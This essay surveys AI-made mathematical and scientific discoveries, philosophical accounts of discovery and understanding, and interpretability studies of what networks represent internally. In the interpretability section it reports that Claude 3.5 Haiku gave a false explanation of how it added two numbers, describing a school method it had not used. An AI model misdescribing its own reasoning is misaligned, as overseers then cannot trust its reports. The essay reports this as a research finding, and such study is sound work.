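$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map with the proof assistant Isabelle the day after the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

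According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem, and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to work on it. It isn't clear how much Alpöge guided the model.

Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University told Mashable that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials", which suggests that the search was too long for people. But an ordinary brute-force search would probably have failed. Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven, the degree of the map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

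Tao also gives a geometric explanation, which people worked out only after they had seen the map. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic is a product of three linear factors, *L*₁*L*₂*L*₃, any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so the multiplication isn't reversible overall. But it is reversible locally, because someone who already knows roughly what the linear polynomial was can tell which of the three it is. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication cut down to three dimensions. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why the cutting down works.

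Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether people could have found the map without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) derives essentially the same map using algebra that a student could follow, making the simplest choice at every step. But he started by observing that the third line of Alpöge's map has *x* as a factor. The derivation shows that the answer was within human reach, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the map was to find beforehand.

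*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) has since extended the result by constructing counterexamples in every dimension above two. Shuhong Gao credits himself with the main idea and Claude Fable 5 with help on the proofs and writing. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

Alpöge's map is closest, on the scale of achievements, to finding a law in given variables. It is one formula that satisfies a stated condition, and people later developed the ideas that explain it.

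### Success rates at a fixed budget

Announcements like these don't show how often AI systems fail. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, worked with the research organisation Epoch AI on a test that measures this. The test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered hard and interesting. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help, within $300 and 72 hours per conjecture.

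OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Most of the money went on failed attempts because nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve.

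The scores may understate what the models can do, because finding an argument and writing it out in Lean are separate tasks. OpenAI's unit-distance proof is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relies on.

Three of Astra's five solutions are proofs and two are disproofs. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit-distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof seemed more likely to need a major new idea. Astra's proofs make that relief somewhat less justified, but when Epoch AI published them, mathematicians had not yet said whether the proofs contained any new ideas.

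By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). That total isn't comparable with Astra's two out of 68, because the later solutions had no common budget. Lean can verify the results in the release that come with formal proofs, as long as the formal statements are right. People have to check the rest, which could take a long time.

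In the same month, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell whether November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself goes beyond existing techniques. So far, AI systems have clearly formed new hypotheses and arguments from known concepts, but nobody has shown that an AI system has invented an important new concept.

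### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In biology, AI systems have mostly proposed hypotheses, and people have run the experiments. Google's AI co-scientist, which the company described in 2025, uses several copies of a language model, some to propose hypotheses and others to criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs and revises the better ones. This automates two steps of inference to the best explanation, listing the possible explanations and ranking them.

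José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. They had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. The system's top hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA packages itself in a shell and takes tails from different viruses to get into different bacteria. The discovery was not fully independent, because the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés told New Scientist that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system put them together. Swanson had similarly combined published findings in his work on fish oil.

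In 2025, the non-profit FutureHouse announced Robin, an AI system that had searched for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs to test. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the data and used the results to propose ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma in Japan. Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris in the cells, but a clinical trial is needed to find out whether it helps patients.

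Both systems formed hypotheses from known concepts, as the model did with unit distances. Biology has moved more slowly, partly because checking an idea costs much more. Suppose one idea in a thousand is right. If each check costs a dollar, finding a good idea costs about $1,000. If each check requires a $5,000 experiment, finding one costs about $5 million, so the system has to be far better at ranking its ideas before anyone tests them.

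Easy checking also helps with training, since developers can automatically score huge numbers of attempts at mathematical problems but can't run a laboratory experiment for every attempt at a scientific one. Mathematical checks are more conclusive too. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, while a drug that works on cells in a dish may not work in a patient.

Even so, Trefor Bazett finds that AI does much better in some fields of mathematics, such as graph theory, than in others (cited in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*).

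### Whether to call it discovery

Some philosophers hold that a system without understanding can't discover anything, however good its results are. In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that a discovery is an achievement, so it requires competence in the field and some awareness of that competence. She considers a Roman child who fell through a hole into the emperor Nero's buried palace. The child found the palace, but it would be odd to credit him with an archaeological discovery.

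The strongest argument for her view is that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. The network that seemed to detect testosterone levels from retinal photographs scored well, but it had not discovered a sign of testosterone in the eye. Requiring competence excludes such cases, and people often can't tell what a network is relying on.

Duede and Friedman reply with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967 she was a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope when she noticed some "scruff" on the chart that didn't look like the rest of the sky. She couldn't explain it, and her supervisor Antony Hewish and others worked out that it came from a new kind of star, a pulsar. Nearly everyone agrees that she discovered it. Duede and Friedman conclude that discovery requires success in revealing or closing a gap in what people know, but doesn't require deep competence or self-reflection.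 On this view FunSearch discovered its packing rule, because people suspected that a better rule existed but didn't know what it was.

On this view, the result matters, not the mind behind it. But Bell Burnell did have a relevant competence, since she knew what the charts normally looked like. The farmers who dug up China's Terracotta Army in 1974 also exposed a gap in what people knew. Duede and Friedman say this was not a discovery, because the farmers exposed the gap by accident. But it is hard to explain what makes something an accident without mentioning what the finder was able to do, so discovery still seems to require some competence, though of a less demanding kind.

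That more limited competence might just be the ability to succeed at a task reliably, for reasons connected with the task. A machine could have it without the rest of what people mean by understanding. FunSearch plausibly had it for bin packing, but the testosterone network did not have it for testosterone.

The unit-distance proof is a harder case for the critics because the model gave detailed mathematical reasons that experts accept. Critics can still doubt that those reasons led the model to the answer. Duede and Friedman point out that scientists often don't know how they arrived at their own ideas either.

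Deciding that a machine made a discovery leaves open who else deserves credit. Duede and Friedman don't claim that AI systems should win prizes. Wood noticed that the model's paper failed to cite earlier work with closely related ideas. She writes that mathematicians assume a person who does this came up with the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model that has in some sense read all the earlier work.

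## Understanding why something is so

OpenAI's model gave detailed reasons for its answer to the unit-distance problem, and experts accept them. Krenn's algorithms gave no reasons for their detector designs. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand why something is so, and whether either system understood why its result holds depends on the answer. But nearly all agree that a person can have a correct explanation and still not understand why.

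Michael Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a student learning why a block slides down a frictionless ramp. Gravity pulls the block straight down, but the block moves parallel to the slope, so there must be another force. The ramp provides it by pushing on the block at right angles to the slope. Beginners find this hard to accept because the ramp doesn't seem to be doing anything, but they can learn by rote where to draw the arrow for this force. A student who does this believes the correct explanation, learned it from a reliable teacher and gets every exam question about ramps right. Strevens thinks she still doesn't fully understand why the block slides the way it does.

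### What the student is missing

Strevens says that understanding why something happens means *grasping* a correct explanation of it, and that grasping a property mostly means being able to recognise instances of it. A student who grasped the ramp's push would recognise the same kind of force when a ladder leans against a wall. Because the explanation has to be correct, Ptolemy did not understand why the planets move as they do, however well he predicted their movements.

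Alison Hills, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, describes the missing element as *cognitive control*. The student who could only repeat a teacher's explanation of planets' orbital periods lacks it too. In her 2016 paper *Understanding Why*, Hills lists what such a student would need to be able to do. If *q* is the reason why *p*, someone who understands why *p* can usually

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*,
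2. explain why *p* in her own words,
3. infer *p* from *q*,
4. infer a similar conclusion *p′* from a similar reason *q′*,
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*, and
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

Understanding why *p* is true depends mostly on being able to handle similar cases, since a student who has memorised *p*, *q* and the word "because" can do much of the rest.

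James Woodward's work on explanation suggests a more specific test, which is whether someone can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For example, someone could answer the question about a heavier Sun using Newton's theory, but not using Kepler's rule alone.

According to Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, doesn't contradict itself and rests on an *intelligible* theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if its qualities help them to use it, so intelligibility depends on their skills as well as on the theory. One sign of it is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing exact calculations. Intelligibility matters because scientists applying a theory to a real case have to decide what to leave out and what to approximate, which is hard without a feel for how the theory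 behaves.

In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) point out that the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and it suits mathematical theories best. Even within astrophysics, some researchers picture how a simulated star will evolve, while others want to see a derivation. De Regt also disagrees with Strevens about whether understanding requires truth. Scientists constantly use idealised models and theories that later turn out to be false, and he thinks a strict truth requirement would mean much of past and present science provides no understanding.

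Finally, Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. Forgetting even one trivial line would have left him stuck, whereas an experienced logician remembers the strategy and a few rules and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld concludes that a person understands something better to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. This is close to Dennett's test for real patterns, but it also requires a person to have the short description in her head and be able to use it to reconstruct the details.

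Some kinds of compression don't seem to improve understanding. A computer could shorten a proof by finding symbols that often appear together, but nobody would understand the proof better. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition concerns people, for whom that sort of compression would be useless. This answers the objection but makes it unclear how to apply the definition to machines, which can use many forms of compression that people can't.

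The accounts can support each other. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) combines de Regt's account with Wilkenfeld's by describing how a good plot compresses a large set of measurements and so lets a biologist see which way a system will change without calculating anything.

### Why ice floats

A simple case shows where two of these accounts, Woodward's and de Regt's, agree and where they differ. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, because its molecules lock into an open arrangement with gaps. A floating object sinks until it has pushed aside its own weight of liquid. So the fraction of a piece of ice that lies below the surface is

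$$\frac{\text{density of ice}}{\text{density of water}} = \frac{0.917}{1.000} \approx 92\%$$

Woodward's test asks what would happen in other circumstances.

| Question | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What if the liquid were pure alcohol? | The ice sinks. | Alcohol has a density of only 0.79. |
| What if gravity were six times weaker, as on the Moon? | The ice floats exactly as deep. | The ice and the water lose weight in the same proportion. |
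| What if the ice were frozen heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron? | It sinks in ordinary water. | The molecules take up almost the same space but weigh 11% more. |
| What if water molecules packed more closely on freezing, as most molecules do? | The ice sinks. | The gaps are what make ice less dense. |

Someone who thinks that ice floats because of trapped air bubbles will correctly say that ice cubes float, but will expect perfectly clear ice to sink. Someone who knows only that ice is less dense than water can answer the question about alcohol by looking up alcohol's density, but can't answer the last question this way, because no table lists the density of an imaginary kind of water.

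Passing De Regt's test means working out the general direction of an effect without doing the arithmetic. For example, one can reason that an iceberg floats higher in salt water because salt water is denser, so the iceberg needs to push less of it aside. If ice is floating in a glass filled to the brim, the glass doesn't overflow when the ice melts, because the ice was already displacing exactly the amount of water it turns into. Squeezing ice near its melting point tends to melt it, because the liquid takes up less room.

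A spreadsheet with the formula above will correctly calculate how much of an iceberg is submerged in seawater (89%) or any other liquid. This answers some of Woodward's questions but doesn't pass de Regt's test, because the spreadsheet uses exact calculation.

Avoiding exact calculation is a reasonable test of understanding for people because we calculate slowly, so a physicist who immediately knows the answer must have some other way of getting it. A neural network does nothing but calculate, so the test for a network should be whether it can get the direction right without solving the equations of the theory in question. That is much harder to check from outside than whether a physicist has worked out the answer on paper.

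### The argument from abilities

On most of these accounts, understanding is at least partly a matter of what someone can do. That suggests a short argument:

1. Understanding why something is so consists in having certain abilities, such as those on Hills's list.
2. Some AI systems have those abilities in some fields.
3. So those systems understand why things are so in those fields.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. It is also fairly modest, since it doesn't imply that the systems are conscious or that a model which understands ice also understands inflation.

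Barman, Caron and colleagues, including De Regt, argue in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024) that understanding is a matter of abilities. They point out that teachers test students' understanding with exams, not by examining their brains. They also see no reason why a mechanism quite different from the human one could not produce understanding, so saying that a language model merely guesses the next word isn't enough to show that it doesn't understand.

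But the comparison with exams only shows that abilities are good *evidence* of understanding, as a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever without being the fever itself. The argument depends on the stronger claim that a system needs nothing beyond the abilities in order to understand.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that seems to have the abilities without the understanding. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side responds sensibly throughout. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the same exchange so far and prints its next line.

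If the judge asks about ice, the machine will explain why ice floats, say that it sinks in alcohol and answer correctly about the Moon. It can also follow the judge's explanations. But nothing inside the machine connects density with floating. If the programmers had mistyped the answer about alcohol, none of its other answers would change. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He holds that two systems could have the same abilities while only one is intelligent.

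Nobody could build this machine. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per letter, so a question of 100 letters is one of about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, possible questions. The machine needs a separate reply for every sequence of questions, since an earlier question can change what a later one means. After *m* questions it therefore needs about

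$$\left(2^{100}\right)^m \approx 10^{30m}\ \text{replies.}$$

Three questions already require 10<sup>90</sup> replies, ten billion times the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. An hour with twenty questions requires about 10<sup>600</sup> replies.

This doesn't rescue the claim that understanding consists in abilities. If it did, anything with those abilities would understand, including machines too large to exist. So Block needs only a coherent description of a machine that has the abilities but doesn't understand.

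Defenders of the ability account can also reply that the machine fails after an hour, whereas a physicist's abilities have no such fixed limit, but Block could make the conversations as long as a human life. Another reply comes from Hanoch Ben-Yami, who agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting romantic lines that a friend whispers to him, so that the man isn't really the one responding. However, it is hard to see how an observer could tell this without finding out about the whispering, which is a fact about how the man produces his words.

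Wilkenfeld's account handles the machine more easily because it doesn't depend only on abilities. The machine produces plenty of information, but from an astronomically long representation, so, like the student who memorised the proof, it doesn't understand.

In an essay excerpted in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block also objects that defining intelligence as a disposition to give *sensible* answers is circular, because "sensible" is already a mental notion. Ordinary descriptions of behaviour often have this problem. The same arm movements could be throwing, or a dance to shake off ants, depending on what caused them. Hills's list may have a similar problem, since "following" an explanation sounds a lot like understanding it. Woodward's questions are less open to this objection, because an examiner can mark the answer "it sinks" without deciding what happened inside the system that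 gave it.

The size of Block's machine doesn't save the original claim, but it does support a weaker one, that broad enough abilities are good evidence that a system is not doing what Block's machine does. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. That is far too small to hold separate replies to even 10<sup>30</sup> single questions, so a model that reliably answers unfamiliar questions across a whole field must be using regularities in the field.

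Correct answers are much weaker evidence of understanding when the test is narrow. A thousand published exam questions and their answers fit easily in a small file, and a model trained on them could pass that exam by retrieving stored answers, as Block's machine does. A model could also compress a field into a patchwork of rough shortcuts that work most of the time. Researchers have started looking inside networks to find out which of these the networks do.

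### Testing for the abilities

The other premise, that some AI systems have the abilities, is a question for experiment. Barman and colleagues propose a standard test, or *benchmark*, that people and machines could both take. It has three kinds of question:

- *What-questions* ask for information, such as the density of ice.
- *Why-questions* ask for an explanation. A good one often includes a contrast, such as why ice floats in water but not in alcohol, since that makes a memorised answer less useful.
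- *W-questions* are Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different. Some change a quantity within the model, for instance by making a spring stiffer. Others change something outside it, for instance by breaking the spring.

Experts in each field would write the questions, keep the answers off the internet and test each system several times. Each system would get a score rather than a pass or fail, because Barman and colleagues think understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit. The child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun by the standards of a classroom, but not by those of an undergraduate seminar, and an undergraduate may not understand it by the standards of a panel of astrophysicists. So if we claim that an AI system understands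 something, we have to say by which standard.

Barman and colleagues proposed this benchmark but reported no scores on it. They mention a 2023 finding that some models could already outperform a college student who had completed one semester of physics, a low standard for a claim about science.

Barman and colleagues also criticise an earlier proposal, from *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). In that paper, Krenn and colleagues adapted de Regt's test to machines and added that an AI has understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. A referee would question the machine and its human student separately, and the machine would count as understanding if the referee couldn't tell their explanations apart. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher can have a bad student, and that the referee might also be unable to tell a confused machine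 from an equally confused student. They would examine the student before and after the lessons, and examine the machine separately.

The results in mathematics provide some evidence for the premise. The unit-distance proof shows that a model can explain a new result well enough to satisfy experts, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. To test for other abilities on the list, someone would have to question the model, for example about why its construction needs number systems of ever higher degree. The models that did so well on BrainBench only had to pick the more likely result, not explain it.

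Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we can reasonably expect a person who explains something well to do well on the other questions too, but that we can't assume the same of a language model. A doctor who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and recognise it in a new patient. A language model's answers come from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, and the ones that produce a good explanation may not be the ones that produce its predictions.

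They compare a model to a jury that is replaced every morning. Each new panel reads some of the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own. The jury eventually has to return a single verdict, which might be right even if no juror understood the whole case, or wrong even if one of them had worked everything out.

If they are right, examiners can't test a model by sampling a few abilities, as they do with students. The model's score on why-questions would be a poor predictor of its score on w-questions, so examiners would have to test each ability separately in each field. This would make the premise harder to establish, and more likely to be true of some abilities than of the whole list.

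Queloz and Beckmann also argue that we should keep asking whether models understand, and not just look at how often they are right. Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis and then suggests a surprising diagnosis for an unusual patient. The doctor would like to know how often it is right in similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she was asking the model. She needs to know whether the model's answer depends on the causes of the disease or only on superficial cues, and they argue that this amounts to asking whether it understands. They propose that a model understands when sound internal mechanisms reliably control its answers. On this view, as on Block's, a record of correct answers would not be enough to count as understanding.

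### Whether understanding requires something more

Some philosophers think that even a system with all the right abilities, produced in the right way, could fail to understand. They disagree about what else it would need.

One candidate is the feeling of grasping an explanation. That feeling isn't sufficient, since the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often feel they understand how a helicopter stays up or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. De Regt holds that it isn't necessary either, and the notes to a 2025 interview with him on the podcast Brain Inspired describe his kind of understanding as independent of subjective awareness. Requiring the feeling would exclude any machine without experiences, but also a physicist who works out the right explanation while too tired to feel anything about it. A subtler version treats grasping itself as a form of conscious awareness,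 not as something a feeling accompanies. Whether that version is right depends on what consciousness contributes to thought.

Responsibility is another candidate. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) notes that good eyesight is an ability, but people with 20/20 vision don't understand more than people with slightly worse vision. A radiologist who has learned to see tumours in X-rays does understand more, he argues, because she has a *skill* that took praiseworthy effort to develop and that she is responsible for having. He concludes that no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding, although people can use algorithms to improve their own.

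Stuart's account concerns pragmatic understanding, which is about being able to do things. It would be too strict as an account of understanding why. For example, people can understand without effort that a tumble dryer isn't working because it is unplugged. Stuart accepts that there may be effortless cases but regards them as deviant.

Responsibility can also mean answering for what one says. A scientist who publishes an explanation has to defend it or withdraw it, and her reputation suffers if she was careless. A model can defend or withdraw a claim during a conversation, but it has no career to lose. In 2011 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a proof about the shortest strings that contain every ordering of a set of symbols. Nobody can hold the author to account, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the author didn't understand the proof.

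A related worry is that a model learned its explanations in the wrong way, by predicting text. Jonathan Kvanvig would reply that how someone learned something matters less to understanding than this suggests. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn a history book full of errors into one full of truths, and he thinks this reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard disagrees because he thinks understanding has to come from a reliable source. But even his requirement wouldn't exclude a model that learned from good textbooks.

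The last candidate is membership of a community. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) holds that scientific understanding belongs to people who can explain claims, challenge them and pass on what they have learned, not to any single individual. On this view, Krenn's detector designs are not yet part of scientific understanding, however capable the algorithms were, because nobody can explain them.

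That is plausible as an account of what science as a whole understands, but less plausible for individuals. In 1866, Gregor Mendel explained the ratios in which pea plants inherit their traits, and biologists largely ignored his work until 1900. He surely understood why the ratios occurred in the meantime. A defender could say that Mendel had learned the standards of a scientific community even though it ignored him. But a model trained on the scientific literature has arguably learned many of the same standards. The requirement would then exclude the model only if the community admits nobody but humans.

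Anyone who uses these additions to argue that AI can't make discoveries has to say whether a felt grasp affects what a system can do. If it doesn't, a system without it could find and test exactly the same explanations. If it does, perhaps because a nagging sense that something doesn't fit keeps a scientist working on a problem, a system without it should be worse at noticing when something doesn't fit, and experimenters can test for that.

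## What trained systems represent inside, and how they fail

Block's lookup machine and a physicist could give the same answers about ice, so a transcript wouldn't show which was which. Ordinary tests of AI systems have a milder version of this problem, because many different programs can answer any finite set of questions correctly and still disagree about everything else. A longer test rules out more of these programs but can't rule out all of them.

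Researchers can read every number in a neural network, follow a calculation from beginning to end, and change it halfway through. They are usually looking for an *internal model*, a structure inside the system that mirrors how the parts of its subject depend on one another and that the system uses to make predictions.

To find out whether a network contains certain information, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to recover the information from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, retinas contain information about a person's sex, but ophthalmologists had always examined them without using it. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers alter its internal numbers and check whether its output changes as they would expect if it did.

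### A network that adds with angles

The clearest success is with *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a third, and keeping only the remainder. Clocks do this with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned to do this with 113 instead of 12.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the philosopher David Freeborn repeated the experiment with a slightly different network. He trained it on a random 60% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. It soon got nearly all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose abruptly to nearly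 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda's team worked out what such a network does after the jump. For example, 110 + 5 is 115, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 113.

1. The network places each number on a circle divided into 113 equal steps of 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees. This puts 110 at 350.44 degrees and 5 at 15.93 degrees.
2. It adds the angles, which gives 366.37 degrees. A full turn leads back to the start, so this is the same position as 6.37 degrees.
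3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer. The number 2 is at 2 × 3.186 = 6.37 degrees, so 2 gets the highest score.

Going round the circle takes care of the remainder. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and it can combine two angles by multiplying and subtracting these:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The score of a possible answer is the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 is only one step away and scores 0.998, a margin too small to be reliable. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles with different step sizes, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. On a circle where each unit counts as 52 steps instead of one, 2 and 3 are 166 degrees apart, so 3 scores −0.97. The answer 15 scores 0.99 on that circle but only 0.75 on the first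 one.

When Nanda's team removed the parts of the calculation that correspond to these circles, the network failed, but removing the other parts did no harm. So the network was using this method.

Later work suggests that such a tidy result is unusual. Freeborn notes that the jump depended on *weight decay*, a training rule that favours simpler solutions by pushing the network's adjustable numbers towards zero. Without it, the network would have gone on memorising. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that similar networks sometimes learn another method, which averages the two points on the circle.

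Large language models can give false explanations of how they reached a correct answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One set of mechanisms estimated the total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, a correct method taught in school but not the one it had used.

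### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

A probe could recover the contents of about 98% of the squares from the network's internal numbers, but the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. The team then changed those numbers so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is hard to explain unless the network was using an internal representation of something like a board.

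Nanda later found that the network represents the board more naturally in terms of "mine" and "theirs" than black and white. A much simpler probe can read the board in those terms.

But a network can encode enough about the board to choose a legal move without encoding the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on Othello moves and then retrained them on new tasks. When they retrained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some discs wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them.

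Still, the networks had learned a lot about the board from training on moves. When retrained to identify which colour had more discs, one of them reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network of the same design that had never trained on moves.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler did, would learn to reason with Newton's laws. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

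A physicist who knows Newton's law needs only a few measurements of the force on a planet to work out the rest. So the team retrained the network on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system and had it predict the others. It did poorly. They then retrained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

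$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The team tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks instead of one law. The comparison program did have an unfair advantage, because the network couldn't have inferred a planet's mass from its positions, which barely depend on that mass. But the retraining data included two true forces from every test system, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance within each system, and it still failed.

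In the main reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an arbitrary symbol for each bin. Liu and colleagues probed that network and found that its internal map of space was distorted, with a circular orbit appearing as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't represent distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

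They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to make the forecasts more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, it could recover the force better than the shape.

Newton's theory explains why. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

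$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}-\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_{\text{now}}|^3}\,\mathbf r_{\text{now}}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the Sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate the pull, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. The ellipse also gave better forecasts, because an error in any single position matters less. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour fitting an ellipse, which is Kepler's method.

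This shows that an ordinary network can represent Newton's force, but the researchers gave it a large hint by hiding everything except the last two positions. They also used the same central mass in every simulation, so they didn't test whether the network could handle a heavier Sun. It almost certainly couldn't, because two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, and the network can't work out the mass of an unfamiliar sun without the acceleration.

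Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems, giving each model 450 positions and ten true forces per system. Most of the models' predictions were poor, even though language models have read Newton's law many times. But the researchers told the models about a planet orbiting a sun without telling them that the numbers to predict were forces, and a person might have missed that too. The test was also small and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

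### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Teachers can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question exposes the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a set of questions a *keystone* if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly.

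A keystone, a small set of questions used to test whether someone understands a concept, only works on test takers who make human mistakes. A model that makes other kinds of mistakes might answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

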